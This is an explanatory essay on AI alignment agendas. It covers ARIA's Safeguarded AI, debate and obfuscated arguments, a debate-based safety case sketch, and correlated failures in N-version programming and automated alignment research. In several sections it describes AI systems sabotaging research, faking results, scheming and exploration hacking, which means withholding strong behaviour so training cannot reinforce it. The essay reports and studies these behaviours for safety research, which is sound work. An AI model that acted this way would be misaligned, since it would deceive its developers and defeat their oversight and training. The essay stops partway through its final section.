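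His interviewer also raised the general worry that a world model only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. Dalrymple replied that the move is worthwhile because the best scientific theories are simple, even when the best engineering designs are not. A proof might be far too complicated for anyone to follow and still rest on assumptions that scientists could check. He thought that writing and auditing such a model might take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI. His reply is a good one for power grids and aircraft, whose physics is well understood, but it helps less with persuasion, which has no comparably simple theory.

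### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a version of the plan, a programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple directed until 2026. ARIA first said the programme would combine world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks and limits the risks of other AI systems. Its three areas of work were a platform for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to help experts use the platform, and real-world applications.

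ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the end of the machine-learning area shortly before applications for its main award were due to close. Commercial models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought the agency would probably have chosen no team, because most of the abilities it wanted to fund would soon exist anyway. The £18 million set aside for the work went to the platform.

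A gatekeeper protects the public only if the developers of dangerous systems agree to use one, so the programme had also relied on political agreement, which engineers could not deliver. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann judged timely international agreement less likely than before. Dalrymple went further in the interview and called a general slowdown no longer viable, mainly because of China's effort to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He still considered the technical plan feasible but thought the political assumption had failed. He now hopes that the same tools will let well-behaved AI systems prove things to each other and cooperate against badly behaved ones.

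Ammann, who succeeded him as director, has focused the programme on cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that the agency also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems such as energy networks. The agency cited urgency and the rapid progress of AI. The change also moved the programme towards problems whose specifications and world models are easiest to write, because the environment a program runs in is already partly mathematical. A US military research programme had already shown that verified software could withstand determined attackers, even aboard a helicopter.

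The programme is still working on the harder parts. According to Dalrymple, a theory of large-scale world models, hundreds of pages long, was due for publication in September 2026, and usable tools by the end of 2027, when the programme ends. Ammann writes that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds tools to help people examine both. It also funds research into how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, a question that no proof can settle. Her plan also lists as an open assumption how much AI can help with this work, which depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI already is.

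### Soares's charge against the whole field

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued more broadly that most alignment agendas leave the same hard problem to somebody else. He thinks the hard problem is keeping an AI system aimed at a chosen goal once its abilities begin to extend far beyond its training. He calls this change in abilities the "sharp left turn", and he draws an analogy with human history. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but culture then made them far more capable, and they used their new abilities for their own purposes, for example by inventing birth control.

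Soares went through the agendas one at a time, mostly as imaginary conversations, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. In one agenda, *eliciting latent knowledge*, developers train a second system, the reporter, to reveal what the first one knows, so that they can catch deception early. Soares asked what happens when the first system suddenly becomes much more capable. If the reporter does not keep up, it can no longer interpret what it sees. If it does, developers have to keep the reporter itself honest. That is the goal of another agenda, truthful AI, which in his view has no method for keeping any system directed at any goal after such a jump. Each agenda could therefore depend on a result that the other did not have.

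He found a similar problem in Eric Drexler's proposal to replace one general system with many narrow services. He argued that either the services lack what makes general intelligence useful, or one of them has it and the whole alignment problem remains in that service. The second case would also fail Dennett's test, because one of the parts is as clever as the whole.

| Soares's verdict in 2022 | Approaches |
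|---|---|
| Attacks part of the hard problem | About 3, all supported by MIRI |
| Might help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | 1 or 2 |
| Mostly does not help, but might make systems slightly safer | About 2 |
| Assumes the hard problem away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more |

The count covers approaches rather than people, and Soares thought the distribution of effort was worse. The last row also combines agendas that assume the problem away, which is a relocation, with agendas that try to avoid it, as Drexler's does, which may be legitimate. Soares was glad that some people were looking for a way round the problem, but he predicted "death by problem not assailed" because hardly anyone was working on it directly.

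Christiano, whose research Soares had criticised, replied at length below the essay. He said Soares had a strong intuition about where the hard part lay but had not made it concrete enough to guide anyone's research. Christiano's group writes down specific ways a system's abilities could outgrow its training, such as long chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error after release, and asks whether a proposed method would still work. If it would not, the group adds the gap to a list of problems to solve.

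Christiano then took Soares's worry case by case. A system might run its own internal search for good plans. Developers could not correct that search directly, so training would have to produce one that was already aligned, and Christiano saw no reason in principle why training could not do this. Or a system might invent new ways of thinking that carry new dangers. Christiano called this a real problem, but argued that a system aligned up to that point would recognise the danger and help to deal with it. That reply depends on alignment lasting until the system starts to redesign itself, which Soares doubts. Still, it replaces a general suspicion with specific claims that other researchers can examine.

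Other sceptics think Soares is too confident that a sharp turn will come. If abilities and good behaviour continue to improve together through training, many of the agendas in his last row address the right problem, and his table is of little use for judging the field. Dalrymple said in 2026 that a sharp left turn was still conceivable but unlikely. The good behaviour of today's models is only weak evidence against Soares, because he wrote in 2022 that his view did not predict much further warning. For the same reason, researchers who doubt him have little chance of testing his view before a sharp turn happens.

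## What does the debate agenda assume between its parts?

Soares complained that alignment agendas tend to rely on results that some other agenda is supposed to supply. Researchers working on *debate*, a form of scalable oversight, have listed many of the results their own plan relies on and the kinds of specialist who might supply them.

Debate builds on *factored cognition*, which means answering a hard question by answering many small ones. A company could use it to find out whether a 300-page contract is fair. Three hundred people each read one page and report anything unfair, thirty more each combine ten of those reports, and one person reads the thirty summaries. AI systems could do the small jobs, and a person could check any one of them. But if page 12 defines "costs" to include the supplier's legal fees, and page 280 makes the customer pay all costs, each page looks fair on its own.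 The reader of page 12 has no reason to report a definition, and the reader of page 280 has never seen it.

An opponent with a reason to look for the trick could find it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system would call the contract fair, the other would quote the two lines, and the judge would need to read only those. They proved that a judge who can check only short arguments can, in theory, settle questions whose full argument is far too long for anyone to read. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

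### Good parts and a bad whole

Factored cognition assumes that people can trust a whole if they can check its parts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this does not follow. He knew how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network, but he still did not understand what goes on inside a trained network. Safety has the same problem, because someone could watch every logic gate in a computer and see nothing suspicious while the computer ran a malicious program.

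Wentworth made a partial exception for groups of well-meaning agents who are capable enough to foresee what the whole group will do. Each could then act to keep the group on course. But the point of factored cognition is to give each worker a job so small that they never see the whole.

Defenders of factored cognition accept that good parts don't always make a good whole, but reply that engineers choose parts that do, and that people already build enormously complicated systems they can understand. One of them thought the real danger was that an equally powerful system nobody understands might be much easier to build. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan to align AI by dividing up the problem has to divide every subproblem that arises, and it can fail if even one doesn't divide well.

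His transistor example proves less than it seems to, because his list of parts leaves out the numbers the network learned in training, which nobody designed. The defenders' examples are also limited. Logic gates compose because their inputs and outputs are exactly specified as high or low voltages. The small jobs in factored cognition instead exchange ordinary language, which Wentworth considered a leaky interface. He pointed out that clients often fail to tell a seller what they want.

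### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate offers a way round this, since nobody has to inspect every part if an opponent will point to the bad one. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested that idea with people, who argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and settling its meaning later, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. They countered the ambiguity trick with *cross-examination*, which let the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, who did not know how the argument had gone since. After several such rule changes, the researchers met a trick they could not stop.

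They illustrated it with a very large number N, the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that N is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime anyway. In one version of the argument, the debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that no number in it is a factor of N. If all ten claims were true, N would be prime, so the reasoning is valid. Nine of the claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but has no quick way to tell which.

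The honest debater can only guess which range contains the false claim. The opponent then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater guesses again. After three rounds, the honest debater has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having followed the false claim. Otherwise, the judge checks a true statement.

The honest debater could instead present a proof that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest one can reply that this long proof contains a mistake somewhere, but that it is impossible to say where. The judge then has two long arguments, each opposed by a debater who suspects a flaw but cannot find it. Barnes and Christiano called such dishonest arguments *obfuscated*. They thought a judge would see through this example, because checking the proof is clearly easier than finding the factors.

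In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater could keep adding claims that would be true if their answer were right and had an even chance of being true if it were wrong. If the answer is wrong, about five of every ten such claims are false, but nobody knows which five, and a debater who may assume several false statements can defend almost anything. Honest arguments did not look very different. Two ran to around 30 questions each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier, and the experiments showed how readily people could exploit it.

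*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why researchers can't simply stop dividing the argument. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, each using a learned shortcut that would take 1,000 further steps to justify to a person. The full justification has a million steps. If the opponent can identify which shortcut is wrong, the first debater has to justify only that one, and 2,000 steps are enough. Otherwise, the opponent has to ask for a justification of every shortcut. The saving therefore depends on an interface assumption that whoever knows an argument is wrong also knows where it is wrong.

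### Four claims and their suppliers

In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a plan for dividing up the remaining problems. The institute would write *safety case sketches*, safety cases for imagined systems that mark where evidence is missing. It would then fund specialists from other fields to supply that evidence. In a talk a few weeks earlier, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) said the aim was to turn each assumption into a theorem or a clean experiment that many people could attempt.

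UK AISI called most of the resulting questions "parallelizable and modular", meaning that work on one need not wait for another and that a newcomer can understand one without knowing the rest of the safety case. But in the same plan, it warned that the links between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot and not completely understood. If so, researchers need to check whether the questions are independent.

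Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) published the first sketch, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, returns something like a research paper, and is then reset. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results, so the company trains it through debate to give correct answers. The argument rests on four claims. The first uses the idea of an *equilibrium*, a state in which neither debater could score better by changing its own strategy.

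| Claim | What it assumes | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium | Systems of realistic size can play that well, training finds such play, and neither debater holds back | Complexity theorists, learning theorists, and researchers who study the insides of trained systems |
| Near that equilibrium, answers are wrong only in a small share of cases | Obfuscated arguments lose, small errors do not change conclusions, and judges have no bias a debater can exploit | Complexity and game theorists for the rules, cognitive scientists and experimenters for the judges |
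| The share of errors stays small in use | The company keeps training the system through debate, often enough to correct any drift | Mostly the company, using methods from machine-learning researchers |
| So few errors cannot cause a disaster | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs cannot coordinate | The company, with security and threat-modelling experts |

Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for some of these assumptions blank and concluded that nobody could yet make a strong argument from the sketch. The last two claims also fail if a single mistake could be catastrophic, which they thought likely for the most dangerous systems.

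The second and fourth claims may not fit together even if both are true, because the second concerns an average and the fourth concerns a single run. An error rate of 1% over 100 runs of 1,000 actions allows 1,000 bad actions. Spread evenly, that is ten per run, which may be too few for sabotage, but a system that could choose when to make its errors might put all 1,000 into one run. Retraining would prevent this only if it happened quickly enough to catch the system partway through that run. UK AISI recognised that the worst case is a system that controls its own failures, but proving the 1% figure does not address that case.

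Some items in the plan may also be larger than their names suggest. The plan lists "systematic human error" as one problem among many. A commenter asked which human errors would not be systematic if one described people in enough detail, and suggested that this item could become as large as the whole alignment problem. The reply narrowed the problem by proposing that researchers assume judges are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, and design rules that report uncertainty whenever the answer could flip depending on which questions those are. This version still assumes a lot about people, as the reply admitted, but theorists can work on it.

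### When a system avoids what training would reinforce

The assumption that neither debater holds back may be only one line of a safety case, but it contains a lot. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries different answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One common method has the system answer the same question several times and compares each score with the group's average. If one answer in eight scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 1/8, so the good answer is above average and training reinforces it. If all eight score 0, none is above average and the system learns nothing from them.

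A system that gives the good answer one time in ten will produce it in 57% of such groups. If it gives that answer once in a million attempts, the answer will appear in about one group in 125,000. In *exploration hacking*, a system strategically lowers those odds so that training does not reinforce the behaviour. For instance, a debater might never use a certain strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

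This undermines the most obvious evidence for the first claim. Developers normally conclude that training has finished when scores stop rising and the answers look reasonable, but scores also stop rising when a debater never tries its better arguments. To tell these cases apart, Buhl and colleagues want an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the system is not passing up large rewards. They call the lack of one a major gap and expect that filling it will take new methods for looking inside AI systems.

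They did list some ideas, such as taking many samples from a weaker, trusted model and using its best answers as a lower limit on what the stronger one should manage. Developers could also freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it was probably playing as well as it could. But the opponent is usually a copy of the same model, and if both hold back, the score will also hardly fall. The test therefore needs an exploration guarantee for the opponent.

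Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately trained to hold back can resist reinforcement learning. However, monitors could detect these models, and nobody has shown a model adopting the strategy unprompted and succeeding with it.

UK AISI's plan lets other researchers work round the gap. One of its proposed remedies is a method for finding the situations in which a system would behave badly, and people designing debate rules can assume that somebody will develop it. This is a reasonable way to divide the work. But an exploration guarantee also depends on the debate rules. It is of little use if the debate rewards the wrong answers, because a system that has explored thoroughly will then have found the best way to mislead the judge.

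### Asking for probabilities

For obfuscated arguments, the sketch relied on a set of debate rules that its authors had not yet published. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, released them in June. The two debaters, called Alice and Bob, have different jobs:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
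3. Alice picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Alice gains if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it is wrong in the other direction. The rules also penalise Bob if his estimates contradict those he gave in the previous round.

In the example of the number N, Bob no longer has to find the false range. He can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a range at random and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this in general. Whatever dishonest strategy Alice uses, there is a set of estimates that she can hardly improve on, and on average she gains almost nothing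 by lying.

Bob can give the same answer to an honest argument. Suppose Alice's ten steps are all true and her conclusion needs every one. If Bob again says that one of them is false, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each step, so Alice can win very little from him. To exclude such cases, the proof requires arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

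For the ten-step argument, ρ is at least 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If eight of twelve drug trials found that the drug works, two of those eight would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so each would need a one-in-four chance of error, and ρ is 4. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is 64 for the trials and 1,000 for the ten-step argument.

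If no stable argument exists, the rules reject the claim even when it is true, which is safe but unhelpful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematics, where every step matters, to a proof assistant such as Lean, and using debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. But many arguments mix the two. UK AISI expected most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point, such as a misreading of the question that invalidates everything after it.

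The proof also shows only that good estimates exist. Its procedure for constructing Bob's strategy needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it on an open question. Its upper bound on the computation Bob needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, and for ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion, though he may need far less in practice. The theorem concerns the sketch's second claim and leaves open the first, that training would produce such a Bob.

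The new rules also drop cross-examination, an earlier repair, so Alice can use one word in two senses in different subclaims, as the contract did with "costs". Buhl and colleagues listed this among the ways a false claim might win, and hoped that later rules would combine cross-examination with the new rules' protection.

Another assumption came up when a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the two must have similar abilities, as copies of one model would, and that the result fails if Alice is much stronger. The mathematics includes this condition, but he conceded that the team had not spelled it out, because they had taken it for granted for years.

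### How much did the new rules change?

Beth Barnes, who had run the human debates, commented on the summary of *Prover-Estimator Debate* that Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) posted for other alignment researchers. The technical work impressed her, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions. In her view, it did not solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always have been safe by distrusting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she and Christiano had wanted a way to recognise the honest arguments among them, including long ones that depend on every step.

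Jacob Pfau thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, because it showed that obfuscation need not let false answers win, though it may still make debate miss some true ones. Both are right about different halves of the contract. The result gives a company a stronger guarantee against being deceived, provided training works, but the company still can't count on getting answers to its hardest questions. Barnes also saw some hope outside the proof, since obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. She and Irving agreed that this called for better experiments with people.

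### A test with a very small model

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train language models under these rules from start to finish. Alice and Bob both began as a Llama model that is tiny by current standards, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

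Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. The researchers adjusted Bob after every round, using the squared difference between his estimates and the truth. They adjusted Alice after every fifth round, but neither Alice nor Bob learned much.

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Bob's estimates become accurate | His accuracy stayed around 60%, with no steady improvement |
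| Alice learns to exploit his errors | Her average reward stayed mostly below zero, and her behaviour barely changed |
| Subclaims support the claim above them | They drifted away from it |
| The judge's verdicts are reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the smaller one, Bob put almost every estimate near 50%, although he had access to the passage.

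Guan and Hou's evidence does not support their conclusion that the failures are structural and not merely a result of model size. Training adjusted Alice only every fifth round, at most 20 times in the main experiment, and penalised her for moving far from her starting behaviour, so it is not surprising that she changed little. The researchers told Bob whether each subclaim was true, which is more help than the rules allow, and he still could not learn to judge them. This suggests that the models were too weak for the task under any rules. Guan and Hou themselves list model size among the likely causes, and note that their debates were too short to test obfuscated arguments.

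The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence about whether strong models would learn to debate honestly. It does show that correct incentives are not enough to make a system learn, a problem the safety case already had to assume would not arise. Stronger models also have limits. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models can keep up this kind of adversarial reasoning for only a couple of turns before their accuracy falls, whereas people can argue through dozens of points. He expected superintelligent systems not to have this difficulty, so tests on today's models may miss the problems that matter most.

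### Several bets in one organisation

In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others left to found Sequent, soon renamed Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies the mathematics of learning to alignment. Resolution plans to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It describes its research as a portfolio of bets that could all fail, but any one of which would give more confidence in safe AI if it succeeded.

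The founders now put more weight on how the research questions connect than the 2025 plan did. They wrote that debate would be "useless" if its equilibria were safe but practical training could not reach them. Learning theory might show which equilibria training reaches and when to intervene, while scalable oversight would provide the target. Groups in separate organisations might exchange such ideas every six months, so they would have time for only a few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. Resolution therefore wants the researchers to talk regularly, many of them in one building, although its research directors will keep much of their independence.

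This is a portfolio in the usual sense only if each project could succeed without the others. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of making AI safe on their own, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. If a safety case needs four independent results and each has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all four is only 41%. Resolution has some projects of each kind. Debate and learning theory look like the second kind where debate needs learning theory to show that training will reach the right equilibrium. In those cases, neither can replace the other if it fails.

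The list of gaps has helped people outside the original team find problems to work on. The plan asked for models that practise exploration hacking, which Jang and colleagues built within about a year, and for trials of the new debate rules with real systems, which Guan and Hou attempted in the same period. The clearest gain came from stating the central theorem exactly instead of promising in general terms that debate rewards honesty. This allowed Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas, to discover that the theorem in the first version was wrong. It had defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. They repaired the proof and joined the paper, whose corrected version appeared in July 2026. For more than a year, anyone who built on that part of the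 safety case had been relying on a mistaken proof.

All this progress came on questions that somebody could already state as a theorem or an experiment, and there has been much less on vaguer ones. Irving said in the 2026 interview that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution, and the exploration guarantee remains a goal. Of the four conditions for a real division, the sketch does best on logic, since a reader can see roughly how the claims would support the conclusion. It fails on supply, and nobody knows whether an exploration guarantee is easier to obtain than a direct way of telling whether an AI system is trying to deceive its developers. Buhl and colleagues hope it is, because rewards are easier to define than deception.

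## Can separate pieces of safety evidence be added together?

The debate safety case fails if any one of its four claims fails. Developers can also arrange safeguards so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail at once, which engineers call *defence in depth*. For example, a company might train an AI system to refuse dangerous requests, have a second system monitor its output, and have people review anything unusual.

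Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from the same cause, such as a language none of them handles well. All three then miss 1% of cases for that reason, plus about 0.07% where their other misses happen to coincide.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Three safeguards all miss | Ten safeguards all miss |
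|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | One case in ten billion |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, seven extra safeguards add almost no protection. A single safeguard that missed 1% of cases would do as well as all ten.

Independence between the safeguards is an interface assumption. No team can check it by testing its own safeguard, because each safeguard misses 10% of cases whether or not the misses are independent. Someone has to run all three on the same cases. In 1,000 dangerous cases, the tester should expect all three to miss the same case once if the safeguards are independent, and about 11 times if a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause. With only 100 cases, the two possibilities would be hard to tell apart.

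Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose one attack in five is hard, and each of three safeguards stops every easy attack but independently misses half of the hard ones. Each safeguard then misses 10% of all attacks. All three miss the same attack in an eighth of the hard cases, or 2.5% of all attacks, which is 25 times the 0.1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

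### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Duplicating hardware works well when the parts wear out separately. In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed a similar method for software, *N-version programming*. Several teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Anyone who multiplies the versions' failure rates to calculate the system's reliability is assuming that the versions fail independently.

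Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

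Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the versions had failed independently.

One pair of versions shows how strong the link could be. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, there would have been about a one in four chance of both failing on the same input even once in the million tests. Version 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs that version 8 failed on.

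Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. The program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

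Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) attacked the experiment for years. They said that Knight and Leveson had relied on students, a small problem, too little testing and a "casual programming process", and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own later experiment with six versions, in which identical faults were rare.

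In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, from around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults when the question was whether the versions failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make versions fail on the same input, and in their own programs some faults that caused joint failures were in unrelated parts of the code. They also noted that their versions had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, although they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard test cases. Their best evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 versions from four universities, tested on 921,000 inputs, which also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part.

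In their reply, Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA group's specification had made the designs of its versions nearly identical. The specification ran to 64 pages and fixed many of the algorithms so that the versions could be compared at intermediate steps. A voter needs comparable outputs, so the more outputs it compares, the less freedom the programmers have to differ.

Knight and Leveson objected only to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, not to using it at all, and they stressed that they had tested only one small application. US regulators interpret their rule for critical aircraft systems as allowing no more than one failure in a billion hours. Testing for that directly would take more than 100,000 years of operation. An engineer could instead test three versions until each seemed to fail less than once in a thousand hours, which takes months, and multiply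 the three rates. But any reliability claimed beyond the measured rates would then rest on the multiplication, which assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify this assumption at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

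### The same test with AI programmers

AI agents have made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 AI models, each of which wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. When these 48 were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. One very unreliable version inflates the expected figure. Among the 13 Pascal versions alone, about 3 shared failures were expected and 419 occurred.

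Many agents made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, if two points are 10 units apart and the third is a tenth of a unit above their midpoint, a circle with a radius of 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 125.

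Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting with every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. The method is useful, but one version caused more than half of all the single-version failures, and the other two versions in its group easily outvoted it. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one version but almost none of the mistakes that versions shared, so 5,452 of the 17,296 groups still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each.

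### Ten papers that share one assumption

Some AI companies hope to have agents do much of their alignment research, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this plan could mislead a company even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research. Three of the four researchers also worked on the debate safety case.

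The aim of such a programme is an *overall safety assessment*, which could take the form of a safety case. It estimates the probability that the next agent is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate can go wrong in two ways. First, a single result may be wrong, for instance because an agent named a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealed the test's purpose to the model it was testing. Second, every result may be right within its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines them may wrongly treat them as independent.

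Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the second kind of error by imagining ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Sharing a theory can make the combined evidence much weaker. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. After the same ten passes, the chance of scheming is still about 9%, and further tests of the same kind would barely lower it.

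Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI researchers because many of them may be copies of one model, with the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training), training data, and biases from the system that scored them. Training also rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers do not notice. Agents can also produce so many papers that nobody can keep track of what the papers have in common.

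Checking the papers two at a time is not enough either. Suppose two safeguards each fail half the time, independently, and a third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work. Any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent safeguards would. But all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent safeguards would.

A company could ask an agent to choose a few key papers, which would be easier to combine. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the company would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. This moves the difficulty of weighing the evidence into the choice of papers. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing scalable oversight methods can help, because these methods have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

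Bowkis and colleagues made this argument without measuring how closely the mistakes of AI researchers match. The nearest measurements come from simpler tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or basic design. It also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

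*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. These figures probably overstate how much the models' biases have in common, because on each question every model's error depends partly on the same outcome. Two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 60% chance will have the same error whether or not it happens.

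A doubt that applies to all AI-written papers should limit how confident anyone becomes, however many papers there are. Some readers of the argument about automated research think it exaggerates the danger of overconfidence, because people will know that AI papers contain mistakes and will give each one less weight. They expect the main harm to be slower progress. Discounting does help, but a fixed discount only postpones the problem. If a company counts each AI paper as a hundredth of a human one, a thousand AI papers still have the weight of ten human papers, and a million have the weight of ten thousand.

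Another reader hoped that AI researchers would build a whole theory of alignment from the ground up, which would make separate test results matter less. Bowkis and colleagues agree that fewer pieces of evidence are easier to combine, and that a single decisive experiment would avoid the problem. Nobody has yet designed such an experiment. A specialist in testing physical machines added that engineers can at least measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, but accepted that this does not help to combine related evidence.

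### Which techniques fail under the same conditions?

A company could try to avoid shared failures by combining different alignment techniques. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first posted in 2025, asked whether seven of these techniques would fail under the same conditions. Besides debate, they considered:

- Human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers.
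- AI feedback, in which another AI system gives the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the combined results to train a stronger one.

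In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique.

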